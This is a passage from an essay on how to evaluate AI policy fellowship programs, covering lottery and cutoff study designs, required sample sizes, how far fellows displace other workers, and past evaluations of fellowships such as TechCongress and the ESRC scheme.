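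### Drawing lots

In a lottery, chance alone separates the two groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about scores. A program can still rank its applicants and hold a lottery only for those in the middle. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyzes this approach, which a scholarship study in Nebraska had used. The top students received aid, the bottom group did not, and a lottery decided for the students in between.

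Suppose a program has 80 finalists and 40 places. It could admit the top 20, reject the bottom 20, and draw lots among the other 40 for the remaining 20 places. Owen and Varian's formula gives the gain in precision over a plain cutoff. If Δ is the share of finalists in the lottery, the study is as informative as a cutoff study with

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as many people. With half the finalists in the lottery, that is 2.3 times as many. With all of them in it, the figure is 4. The formula assumes that the program admits half its finalists, that ranks are evenly spread, and that outcomes rise or fall with rank in a straight line.

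The drawback of the lottery is that about ten of the 40 fellows will be people whom the program would otherwise have rejected. This does little harm if the ranking in the middle is mostly noise, and there is some reason to think it is. When a senior AI safety researcher reassessed 60 junior researchers, the two who had done best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

A program that doesn't want a broader lottery can draw lots only among applicants with identical scores. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 proposal for this kind of lottery. Start-Up Chile ranked tied companies at random. Ties may be common when reviewers score on a five-point scale, and staff have to break them somehow.

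Somebody outside the selection team lists the tied or middle-ranked applicants in order, pairs adjacent applicants, and picks one from each pair at random. Pairing keeps the two groups similar even in a small cohort. The evaluator then compares the outcomes of everyone who won, including those who declined, with the outcomes of everyone who lost, and divides the difference by the difference in participation rates, as before. Comparing only participants would bring back selection bias.

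A waitlist can also provide a comparison group. In one version, every applicant in the lottery gets a place, and the draw decides who starts this year and who starts next year. This is easier to accept because nobody misses out. But the comparison ends when the second group starts, so it can't distinguish a lasting career effect from a faster start. People who know they have a place next year may also put off looking for a policy job, which would exaggerate the program's effect.

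In the second version, the program puts its reserve candidates in random order and works down the list as admitted applicants decline. Those who never get an offer serve as a comparison group for as long as the evaluation tracks them. Because offers stop once the last place is filled, the group that received offers includes slightly too many people who were bound to accept, so the analysis should give those who accepted a little less weight. A cohort with only two or three late withdrawals will produce very few comparisons, but the program only has to randomize the order of its list.

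### How many people a study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Evaluators usually want 80 percent. If p₁ is the share of fellows in policy and p₀ the share of the comparison group, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

If half the comparison group works in policy, a study needs about 35 people in each group to detect a 30-percentage-point effect and about 167 to detect a 15-point effect. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample because sample size depends on the inverse square of the effect.

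These figures are for a lottery. A cutoff study needs more people because admission depends on the score, so the evaluator has to separate the effect of admission from the relationship between scores and outcomes. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, explains in Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* that the sample has to be 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as large as a lottery's, where ρ is the correlation between score and admission. That is 2.75 times as large for bell-shaped scores centered on the cutoff, and 4 times as large for evenly spread ones.

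Both figures assume that the evaluator uses every score. Dropping scores far from the cutoff increases the sample size needed. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, Deke and Dragoset used data from four education studies and found that a cutoff study needed 9 to 17 times as many students or schools as a randomized trial.

| Effect to detect | Lottery, both groups | Cutoff study, all scores (×4) | Cutoff study, with a window (×9) |
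|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 70 | 280 | 630 |
| 20 points | 180 | 720 | 1,620 |
| 15 points | 334 | 1,336 | about 3,000 |

Declined offers increase the required sample size further. In McKenzie's example, a trial needs 264 people, while a cutoff study needs 6,568 after allowing for a window around the cutoff and for the cutoff changing participation by only 60 percentage points. Economists mostly use the cutoff method on large administrative datasets. According to Swartzentruber and Kaizar, the median sample in 110 economics studies was 21,561, and only three had fewer than 500 people.

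No AI policy program has nearly this many finalists. The feasible alternative is to compare the ten people on each side of the cutoff as though a lottery had separated them, without correcting for score. This requires only as large a sample as a lottery would, but any difference that already existed between the groups biases the estimate. A program that contributes 20 people per cohort would need four cohorts to detect a 30-point effect and 17 to detect a 15-point effect. Seven programs that each run one cohort a year could together detect the 15-point effect in three years.

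When pooling programs, the evaluator should compare each fellow with near misses from the same cohort and, because programs score on different scales, measure each applicant's distance from their own program's cutoff. The programs also have to agree on what counts as a policy job. Pooled records would show when someone who narrowly missed one fellowship won another, which a single program might never notice. The result is an average across the seven programs, so it can't show whether one is much better than the rest.

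A small study can also mislead when it finds no statistically significant effect. With 35 people in each group, a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 33-point gain. The evaluator should report that range, because readers may otherwise conclude that the program doesn't work.

### What a program would have to do

The auditor of the 17 AI safety talent programs proposed a cutoff study using past cohorts. Most of the work would be administrative.

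The program first needs a proper basis for using the applications in research, because people submitted them to get a fellowship. It can ask past applicants for consent, or document why it has a legitimate interest in the research, replace names with codes and report no individual's results. Asking is more courteous, but narrowly rejected applicants who have left the field may be the least likely to reply, which would distort the comparison. For future cohorts, a consent checkbox on the application form would solve this problem.

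The evaluator should then publish a dated plan stating the outcome, the window and the method of analysis before anyone looks at the results. If the program does nothing and the evaluator tests ten independent outcome measures, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The program should also promise to publish the results whatever they are, because otherwise it could run the analysis privately and release it only if it is flattering.

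The people who classify jobs should not know who was admitted. A coder who sees the fellowship on a profile may be more likely to count a vague job at a think tank as AI policy. Someone else can reduce each profile to the employer, title and description of the job held on the outcome date, and give the coder only that.

The auditor suggested measuring outcomes 18 months after the admission decision, which suits a short training program. A Horizon or AAAS fellow might still be in a funded post then, so for year-long fellowships it makes more sense to measure 18 months after funding ends, and to check applicants who narrowly missed admission on the same date. Further checks at three and five years would show whether the gap between the two groups lasts. The date each person first took an ordinary policy job is also worth recording, because it shows how much sooner the program gets people into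 such jobs.

### Objections

A staff member of the training program ML4Good pointed out that a program may have no fixed number of places and instead admit everyone who clears an absolute bar, whether that is 15 people or 25. A cutoff study still works in this case, because an absolute bar is a cutoff, like the one on Start-Up Chile's pitch scores, but the objection is stronger against lotteries. If a program has room for everyone it considers good enough, a lottery would mean turning away some of them or admitting people below its bar.

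The same commenter raised a more serious problem. ML4Good runs its program mostly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a cutoff study never compares them with anyone. The auditor replied that the program may make the least difference to the strongest applicants, because they are the most likely to succeed without help. The accelerator study gives this some support, since schooling appeared to help companies near the pitch cutoff more than a plain comparison of schooled and unschooled companies would suggest, perhaps because the top scorers could have found good advice elsewhere.

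But this doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose each of the top three fellows is worth 20 times as much as any of the other 12, and the program raises their chance of working in policy by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the others. The top three account for 3 × 0.1 × 20 = 6 units of value, and the rest for 12 × 0.4 × 1 = 4.8. A cutoff study would measure the 0.4 effect but miss more than half the value. It is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to fund five more places than for deciding whether the program should exist. For the top applicants, written job offers from the time of admission are probably the best evidence available.

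Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that his program can't assign people at random because mentors volunteer their time and choose whom to work with. Policy hosts also choose whom to take, but a program can admit people to its pool by lottery and let hosts pick from that pool. The evaluator then compares everyone who won the lottery with everyone who lost, whether or not a host took them, because hosts may turn people down for reasons that also affect their later careers. A lottery is harder to run in programs like MATS, where mentors make the admission decision.

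Many people feel that a lottery is unfair to an applicant who ranked higher and lost. Defenders answer that a ranking among near equals is partly luck, and that applicants who know the rules in advance get what they agreed to. RoRI notes that some research funders already enter near misses and near winners in a random draw. One commenter on the audit suggested giving applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they had reached the selected group. That seems kind, but it would also help them in the job market, so the measured effect would leave out some of the value of being chosen.

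Kidd also argued that AI is advancing too quickly to weaken any cohort, and that the most important results of a MATS cohort take 6 to 18 months to appear. This argument has some force against a lottery. If a year-long fellowship starting in early 2028 assigned places by lottery, results from 18 months after it ended would arrive in the second half of 2030. That would be too late to be useful to someone who expects the main decisions about AI to come before then.

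The auditor replied that a retrospective study would not require randomizing anyone or delaying a cohort, and that the fellows and near misses of 2022 to 2025 already have careers to examine. A few programs could probably assemble their scores and the public job histories within months. The results would be imprecise and would describe earlier versions of the programs, but they could be ready before the next round of grants.

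## Whether the job would have been filled anyway

Comparisons with finalists and near misses estimate how much a program changed Ruth's career. They don't show who, if anyone, would have filled her Senate committee position during the fellowship or the agency job she held three years later. The displacement rate can be close to 0 for one of these jobs and close to 1 for the other, so an evaluator should estimate it separately for each.

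### A fellow the host gets for free

A host that pays nothing for a fellow can often add one without giving up anybody else. For example, *2 U.S.C. § 5321. Employees of Members of House of Representatives* limits each US House member to 18 permanent employees and four others, such as interns, part-time staff and temporary staff. But the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026) lists fellows under staff whom the House does not employ, separately from the ceiling on employees. An office with all 18 posts filled can therefore presumably still take a TechCongress fellow, and it doesn't have to pay the salary from its own budget.

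The displacement rate for a free fellow in Congress is therefore probably low, but it isn't zero. An office that was thinking of hiring a technology staffer may put that off while a fellow does the work, though it may then spend the money it saved on a caseworker or a press assistant. Fellows can also displace other fellows. If an office has room for only one, taking a Horizon fellow may mean turning away one from AAAS, who then has to look elsewhere.

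At a small think tank with only one person who can supervise, that person's time may limit how many junior staff it can take on. A fellow then takes the place of a junior researcher whom the supervisor would otherwise have managed, even though the think tank doesn't pay the fellow's salary.

### A fellow the host pays for

An executive-branch office that pays for its own AAAS fellow could usually have hired a contractor or a temporary scientist instead. An evaluator should therefore start from a displacement rate near 1 and look for reasons to lower it.

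Hiring rules can be such a reason. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. An order that October required a committee in each agency to approve every vacancy the agency filled. Under rules like these, an office may have money and work but no permission to hire, and a fellow may be the only person it can get. Whether the limits apply to a fellow depends largely on the fellow's legal status. NIH's fellows, as temporary federal employees, may come under the same limits as other staff, while a fellow on Horizon's payroll probably doesn't use up a hiring slot.

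### A former fellow in an open competition

When Ruth later applies for an advertised agency job, the post and the salary already exist, so if she hadn't applied, the agency would probably have chosen someone else. Junior jobs in Congress also attract plenty of applicants. In an April 2026 bulletin from the House's vacancy service (HVAPS, 2026), an office representing a Texas district advertised a job paying $50,000 to $55,000 and said it would contact only applicants selected for interviews because of the large volume of applications. The displacement rate for such a job is close to 1.

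A strict hiring ratio makes a fellow who costs the office nothing more likely to add to its staff, since the office can't hire anyone itself. But the ratio also fixes the number of permanent jobs, so a former fellow who wins one almost certainly keeps someone else out.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It assumes that the program raises a fellow's chance of working in policy by 0.7 during the fellowship year and by 0.3 in each of the next five years. It also assumes, for now, that displaced people leave policy altogether.

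| Period | Career effect × years | Displacement rate | Added role-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship year | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Next five years | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 0.86 |

Displacement cuts the total by more than half. About two-thirds of what remains comes from the fellowship year, which retention rates don't count.

### What supply and demand predict

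Economists have a standard way to estimate how many jobs come into being when one more person wants to work in a field. It depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks when pay falls by 1 percent. One more willing worker raises employment by

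e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)

Suppose AI policy think tanks employ 200 people at $100,000 each, the elasticity of labor demand (e_d) is 1.5, and the elasticity of labor supply (e_s) is 0.5. One more qualified person now wants a job, which raises supply by 0.5 percent. Each 1 percent fall in pay increases hiring by 1.5 percent and leads 0.5 percent of workers to leave, which together absorb 2 percent more supply, so pay falls by 0.25 percent, or $250. Employers then hire 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 percent more people, which is 0.75 of a person. The other 0.25 is the average number of people who would have worked at a think tank but now do something else. At that rate, a program that brings 100 such people into the field adds 75 workers.

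Now suppose the jobs are 20 technology posts on congressional committees, and the committees will fill exactly 20 whatever the pay. Then e_d and the result are both 0. If a program adds 100 applicants for these posts, there will still be 20 technology staffers, though they may be better ones.

Most cases lie in between. 80,000 Hours notes that the answer is 0.5 when the two elasticities are equal. In a comment on Kuhn's blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

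One extra applicant could change pay or the number of jobs, though most change neither. If 1,000 extra applicants would lead employers to create 500 jobs, each applicant creates half a job on average.

A more serious problem for policy jobs is that government pay follows fixed scales. 80,000 Hours describes a similar problem under a minimum wage, where an extra willing worker only lengthens the queue. The formula's mechanism barely operates in government, so an extra applicant will add close to 0 workers wherever there is a queue. Employers at the other extreme will hire anyone good enough and can't find enough such people. 80,000 Hours thought this was true of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and that taking a job there added close to one worker. Placement program evaluators therefore need to know which jobs have a queue of qualified people before choosing any elasticities.

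### A French experiment that measured the harm to others

Studies usually can't detect displacement by comparing people who got help with people who didn't. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment designed to detect it. France was paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Each graduate was supposed to meet a caseworker weekly. The agency received up to €2,100 per graduate, most of it only if the graduate found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work.

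The economists first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). Then they randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer. This gave them two groups without an offer, one in areas where others were offered help and one in areas where nobody was. If the program did not harm job seekers without an offer, these two groups should have done equally well.

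Among people who had no job at the start, the results after eight months were as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same area | +2.5 points |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the program | −2.1 points |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the program | +0.4 points |

Most of the 2.5-point gap arose because people without an offer did worse than they would have without the program, but an ordinary evaluation would have reported the whole gap as the program's effect. Only 35 percent of those with an offer enrolled, so the direct benefit was small. The gains had disappeared after a year, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized evaluations.

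The harm is less certain than the table suggests. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level. The economists found clear harm among men but not among women, which they hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. They also couldn't show that the harm grew with the share of eligible graduates who got help. Those graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so even large differences in the share who got help changed the competition only a little.

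The pattern across markets is more informative for policy jobs. Harm was greatest in depressed areas during the recession that began in 2008, and J-PAL reports a 7.7-point loss for people without an offer in the most competitive markets. Harm was also larger in occupations where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. Former fellows who competed with laid-off officials for agency jobs in 2025 were in a similar position. The French program mostly prepared people for existing vacancies, so its results apply to former fellows in open competitions but have little bearing on free placements.

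The experiment also shows a weakness in comparing fellows with finalists. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 finalists compete for ten committee jobs and nobody else applies. Without the program, five people from each group would get a job. With it, eight fellows and two finalists do, and the committees still employ ten people. The gap between the groups is six percentage points, twice the program's true effect of three points on fellows' careers, because the finalists lost the three jobs that the fellows gained.

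If 5,000 others also want those ten jobs, the finalists lose almost nothing, since they were unlikely to get one anyway. Comparing fellows with finalists then gives the right career effect, but the fellows still displace somebody. A study that finds no harm to finalists therefore doesn't rule out displacement.

### What happened at firms that won a worker

Visa lotteries offer evidence from the employer's side. The US government caps the number of three-year H-1B visas that firms can use to hire skilled foreigners. For fiscal years 2006 and 2007, it held a lottery among applications that arrived on the day the cap was reached. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2021) uses tax records to compare winners and losers among 2,750 firms. Because some firms had several applications, it counts how many more visas each firm won than the odds predicted.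 A firm with four applications and a one-in-four chance on each would be expected to win one, so if it won two, one was due to luck.

Each extra visa reduced the number of other workers at the firm by about 1.5. The economists couldn't rule out that the true figure was 1, which would mean that firms without the visa hired somebody else instead. Their other methods gave estimates between 0.7 and 1.5. Firms that won visas didn't patent more.

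*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different result with the larger lottery of April 2007. Across about 20,000 firms, one more win raised total employment by 0.83 workers, and the effect lasted at least five years. If each win added one visa holder, it displaced only about 0.17 of another worker. Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by a full worker per win. Doran and colleagues, who had also studied the April 2007 lottery, found that each visa displaced about 0.75 of a worker.

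Part of the difficulty is that the government kept no list of the losers in 2007, so both teams had to reconstruct one from forms that firms file before applying. Mahajan and colleagues then studied the 2020 lotteries, where they could see who won and lost, and again found that winners grew without significantly reducing their American-born staff. This makes low displacement more plausible for firms like these, but two careful teams with good data still disagree by a factor of four about the same lottery. An evaluator of a 35-person fellowship should expect, at best, a wide range of estimates.

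These firms had already decided to pay for a worker, so they resemble hosts that pay for their fellows. Unlike a House office, they could also grow if the new worker brought in revenue. A think tank may be closer to a firm, because a good fellow can help it win a grant that pays for more staff. A better parallel for offices with a fixed number of posts is academic mathematics, where the economists David Card and Giovanni Peri, cited in a Mercatus Center review of immigration research, expected strong displacement because the number of positions in top institutions is relatively rigid.

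### Following the runner-up

Doran and colleagues measured only what happened inside each firm, and noted that the people it didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. The lawyer who would have had Ruth's job may also take another job and start a chain of displacements, which ends when somebody leaves policy or fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Suppose each displaced person has a 0.5 chance of taking a policy job that someone else would have filled, a 0.2 chance of taking one that would have stayed empty, and a 0.3 chance of leaving policy. The first person has a 0.2 chance of filling a job that would have stayed empty. There is a 0.5 chance that the chain continues to a second person, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A third person adds 0.05, and so on. The total chance that someone in the chain fills a job that would have stayed empty is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

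Each displacement therefore reduces the policy workforce by 0.6 of a worker instead of a whole one. On the earlier figures, the fellow adds about 1.4 role-years, up from 0.86. An evaluator who traces only the first two people in the chain would find 0.3 of the 0.4 difference, so a short follow-up is much better than none.

The supply-and-demand formula counts jobs across the whole field, so it already includes the chain of job moves that follows a placement. Evaluators who use it should not also credit the runner-up's next job. If the formula gives 0.5, a fellow adds half a worker to the field. Someone who treats the other half as a displacement rate, and then assumes that half of the displaced people find new policy posts, will get 0.75 by counting those posts twice.

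People further along the chain are also less likely to work on what the funder cares about. The runner-up for an AI job may well take another AI job, but the person he displaces could end up working on broadband. For a funder interested only in AI, the 0.4 should be smaller.

In *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a civil servant describes a more hopeful version of the chain, in which each displaced candidate goes to an organization that would otherwise have hired someone weaker. This requires a real difference in skill between the candidate and the person they displace at every step.

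### The replaceability argument and its correction

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people to compare themselves only with whoever would have taken the job instead, and suggested that the direct impact of a job was typically near zero. It used this as a partial defense of taking harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the harm anyway.

The 2015 correction apologized for that simple version because it may have put people off jobs at valuable organizations, including 80,000 Hours itself. It gave three reasons why replacement is incomplete: the employer may find nobody else at that salary, the person who got the offer is probably better than the runner-up, and the runner-up is free to do something else useful. It added that even if replacement halves the effect of a very valuable job, the remaining half is still large.

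The early argument was right that a program can't take credit for all the work its fellows do. It is also nearly right about an advertised junior job with many similar applicants, if those who miss out leave the field. The correction is right that nobody should assume this in general, and it fits free placements and rare specialists better. But it relied partly on organizations' reports that they struggle to hire, and a House office with many applications for a $50,000 job is in a different position. The correction included no numbers for telling these two situations apart.

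### Which AI policy workers are scarce

Recent evidence suggests that AI organizations have many junior applicants and too few senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported the results on the EA Forum. The interviewees described organizations that had money for more staff but too few experienced people to supervise them, and so hired only people who needed little supervision. Some larger organizations instead had internal headcount limits that kept them from growing.

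For policy jobs, the interviewees most often said candidates lacked a combination of policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how agencies and Congress work. MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research, so its evidence on policy jobs is more limited.

A review of published hiring evidence from spring 2026 estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Its author guessed that governance and policy programs produced a few hundred more, and was less sure about the policy job market than about any other part of the field. Some policy programs had accepted fewer people than they had room for, although most had received plenty of applications.

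These findings suggest that displacement rates vary among fellows. A new graduate who completes a fellowship and wins a junior think tank job has probably displaced someone similar, and that person may well leave the field. A former agency official who also understands machine learning may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed open for a year. A mid-career engineer like Ruth already has technical skill, and the placement gives her the government experience that employers said was missing, so she may compete with far fewer people after the fellowship than before it.

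Senior people can add more than one job each. If a think tank can't hire two junior analysts because nobody has time to manage them, a senior hire with time to do it may add three workers in total. The supply-and-demand formula can't give a number above 1 because it treats all workers as interchangeable. Junior fellows who are free to the host still use up supervisors' time, and a program that places many of them at the same few think tanks could displace the hosts' own junior staff.

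Applicant counts are a poor measure of how scarce qualified candidates are. The spring 2026 review found that hundreds of people apply for some general jobs in AI safety and that almost none meet the employers' expectations. How long a job stays open is better evidence, unless slow paperwork caused the delay.

### What a program can record

A program can get a first estimate of displacement by asking hosts. It should ask before they know whether they will get a fellow, and the question should be specific: "If no fellow joins you this year, who will do this work, and when would that person start?" Hosts that want another free fellow have a reason to say "nobody", so the program should also ask whether the office has a vacancy, a salary set aside or a job description, and check whether it has advertised the job.

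An evaluator can turn the answers into a displacement rate by counting the months for which someone else would have held the job. Suppose 28 of 40 hosts would have hired nobody, eight would have hired someone after three months, and four after six months. Over a twelve-month fellowship, the displaced work is 8 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 years out of 40, so the displacement rate is 0.2.

For former fellows in ordinary jobs, the hiring manager can say whether there was a runner-up good enough to hire and how long the job had been open. A program needs to know whether the runner-up took another policy job within a year, but not the runner-up's name. If the manager would have had to advertise again, the fellow's work during that delay counts as added. At the federal average of 98 days per hire, starting over would have left the job empty for more than a quarter of its first year. The civil servant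 who described the chain of candidates listed, as one benefit of their own career, filling an important job that might otherwise have been vacant for a couple of months.

A stronger test would compare hosts that got a fellow with those that wanted one and didn't, as the visa studies did with firms. Horizon says most of its fellows get several offers, so every cohort has offices in both groups. The program can count the AI policy staff in each group, excluding the fellows, before the placement and two years after it. Suppose the average rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in offices that got a fellow and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the others. If the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, the fellowships created 0.1 posts per office, or four posts across 40 offices. Fellows probably choose the offices that are keenest on AI, so the true figure may be lower. When a fellow finds several offices equally attractive,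 the program could draw lots among them.

Counting permanent posts is useful because a new post is an addition even if the host gives it to someone other than the former fellow. In a House office already at the limit of 18 permanent employees, however, a new AI post has to replace some other job, and the program should ask which one. The House publishes its offices' payrolls every quarter, so part of the count can be done without a survey, though job titles often don't show who works on AI.

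## What an expert changes inside the office

The formula valued Ruth's year on the committee at 1.3 and the lawyer's at 1.0, but both numbers were made up. To estimate them, an evaluator has to find out what the office did differently because Ruth worked there. Her career and the displacement rate don't show this, because she could have held a job that nobody else would have filled and spent the year writing memos that nobody read.

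Assessments of placement programs often look only at whether experts get jobs. When Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors, it cited Horizon's record of securing top positions for experts and listed the departments that had taken them. That record shows Horizon can place experts, but several more things have to happen before a policy changes.

### From advice to outcome

Suppose a bill before Ruth's committee would require developers to test medical AI systems before hospitals use them. Ruth notices that the draft would let a developer test a system on the same data used to train it, which proves little. For patients to benefit, she has to raise the problem, the committee has to change the draft, Congress has to pass the bill with the change intact, and developers have to run better tests as a result. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have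 happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ruth raises the problem and nobody else would have | 0.5 |
| The committee changes the draft | 0.4 |
| The bill becomes law with the change intact | 0.05 |
| Developers run better tests as a result | 0.5 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.005, or one chance in 200. If better tests would prevent 1,000 misdiagnoses, Ruth's remark prevents five on average, but 199 times out of 200 it prevents none.

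It is better to record how far each piece of advice got than to count laws, which would show nothing for most fellows, or memos, which would credit a great deal of work that led nowhere. Advice can also change along the way. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, writes that technical knowledge in Congress typically comes from committee staff, who brief members. Each member's personal staff then interpret the briefings and adjust them to the member's priorities. A fellow on a committee may never learn what happened to her advice.

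### The 2018 evaluation of TechCongress

In 2018 TechCongress used a Ford Foundation gift to commission an evaluation of its first three classes. According to *Our first three years*, the program mainly wanted to know what helps fellows contribute to their hosts' work. Shorr, the consultant who did the evaluation, interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staffers who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. He waited until current fellows were in their third month so they would have some experience to describe.

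Shorr asked all ten fellows which tools they had used to act on an issue. The first two columns below show the counts from the TechCongress report, and the third adds what an evaluator would still need to learn.

| Tool | Fellows who used it | What would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 | The recipient did something it had not planned to do |
| Staffing hearings | 6 | A question or answer changed a later decision |
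| Meetings in the office | 5 | The office rejected a claim it would have believed |
| Roundtables | 3 | The office acted on something it learned there |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 | A member or senior staffer followed the advice |
| Bills | 2 | The bill advanced and would not have existed otherwise |

One fellow each mentioned resolutions, amendments, commissioning studies and finding information quickly. Letters were popular partly because they are easy to learn to write and a member can send one without a vote. One fellow thought letters shamed recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

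The interviews are most useful for showing how a fellow might matter. Supervisors valued having someone who could tell when a lobbyist's technical claim was wrong. One fellow called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Counting documents would miss this influence, because when it works, the proposal is never introduced as a bill.

Some of the answers cast doubt on the idea that a fellow's expertise makes the difference. A supervisor said a fellow had made the office "so much faster", which any capable extra worker might have done. A fellow with a lot of policy experience credited their success more to being an activist than a technologist. Another admitted that they had probably created more work than they saved at first, since colleagues had to fix what they did. In the early weeks, a fellow may therefore be less useful than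 an ordinary staffer.

None of this is an estimate of the program's effect, and Shorr didn't set out to produce one. He wrote that the project "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness" as a typical evaluation would, and he put suggestions about TechCongress's operations in a separate confidential report. He considered the program's success evident from its placements, its reputation, satisfied fellows and hosts, fellows' productivity, and the decisions by Senators Ron Wyden's and Brian Schatz's offices to keep their fellows as permanent staff. The two hires are good evidence that those offices valued their fellows, but they don't show that either office made different policy because of them. If the posts were new, the hires are also relevant to whether fellows displace other staff.

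The design also made favorable answers more likely. The report names all 17 interviewees, so a supervisor with a complaint might have worried that readers could guess its source. Shorr's published questions cover what fellows did and whether offices' priorities changed, but not what the offices would have done without a fellow. Seven of the ten hosting decisions were based mainly on committee assignments, which suggests that many of these offices would have worked on technology anyway.

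### Evaluations in Britain and California

The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, placed 24 academics in government departments and other policy bodies from 2021. For *Stepping Out* (2024), Flinders and Benson-Egglenton interviewed 18 of them and 11 host staff, and concluded that the scheme had exceeded its original ambitions. Their examples of policy impact include support for agreements with foreign governments, online tools that every department can use, and a citation in a parliamentary debate of work that one of the academics had contributed to.

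One fellow said that 18 months of work had helped distribute £400 million of public money for decarbonizing transport. The department would have distributed the money anyway, so the fellow's impact is the difference the work made to how it was spent. If the fellow's analysis moved 5 percent of the money to projects that were 20 percent better, the gain was 0.05 × 0.2 × £400 million, or £4 million. Those percentages are invented, and an evaluator would need to see the allocation before and after the analysis to replace them.

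Flinders and Benson-Egglenton acknowledge that causal links are hard to pin down, because fellows often contributed to broad discussions at the start of a policy review. Timing was also a problem, as one fellow who had finished in August was still waiting early the next year for the government to approve the resulting reports. Their later article, *Understanding the dynamics of research–policy fellowships* (2025), describes a fellow who had understood the job as connecting officials with researchers, while the host expected a written report. The fellow thought the work had gone well, but the line manager seemed disappointed. A program should agree with each host beforehand on what would count as a result, because otherwise the fellow and the host can judge the same placement differently.

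The California Council on Science & Technology (CCST) has placed scientists with the state legislature since 2009. Outside consultants evaluated the program regularly over its first decade and tried to determine whether fellows' technical input had affected whether bills were approved, improved or rejected. This outcome is closer to a policy effect than anything TechCongress measured. In a survey after the first ten years, 89 percent of 67 former fellows said their offices had changed course after they pointed out an incorrect technical interpretation, and 56 percent said this happened weekly or monthly. These figures come from a 2025 article in Issues in Science and Technology by five people connected with the program.

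The question was good because it asked about a specific kind of event. But the fellows were judging their own influence, and trainees in the job-training experiment were poor judges of what a program had done for them. An office might also have caught the error later without a fellow. The survey would be more convincing if each fellow had described the most recent case and the consultants had checked it against the office's drafts.

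The US Agency for International Development (USAID) hosted 133 AAAS fellows from 2018 to 2022. According to USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*, the fellowship's managers met each fellow's mentor in the host office and asked them to rate the statement "The fellow's scientific input is evident in office work". The fellow was absent for part of the meeting, which allows some candor, but mentors who had chosen their fellows were still partly rating their own decision.

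### Comparing host offices with offices that had no fellow

None of these evaluations compares host offices with offices that had no fellow. Difference-in-differences can do this, using offices rather than people as the unit of analysis. Suppose host offices produced an average of 1.0 AI-related bills, amendments and letters in the year before their fellows arrived and 2.2 in the fellowship year, while similar offices without fellows went from 0.9 to 1.7. Output rose by 1.2 in host offices and by 0.8 in the others, so the estimated effect is 0.4 documents per office.

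Comparison offices should match the hosts on party, committee assignments and earlier work on AI, because offices that want an AI fellow are usually interested in AI already. Irwin's example is Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas who announced in October 2026 that he would hire his own AI fellow for the next Congress. In June he had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, and in July he had co-sponsored another on shutting models down. An evaluator who later compared his office with an average one would credit the fellow with an interest in AI that Moran already had. As with counts of new posts, the best comparisons are offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one.

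Document counts also vary a lot from office to office. If the year-to-year change has a variance of 6, the sample-size formula from the section on cutoffs gives 7.85 × (6 + 6) ÷ 0.4², or about 589 offices in each group, but the House has only 435 members. An outcome that fellows affect more directly needs a much smaller sample. Suppose experts who don't know which offices had fellows check AI documents for technical mistakes, and find that 80 percent of documents from host offices are sound, compared with 50 percent from other offices. About 36 documents in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference, or somewhat more if several come from the same office.

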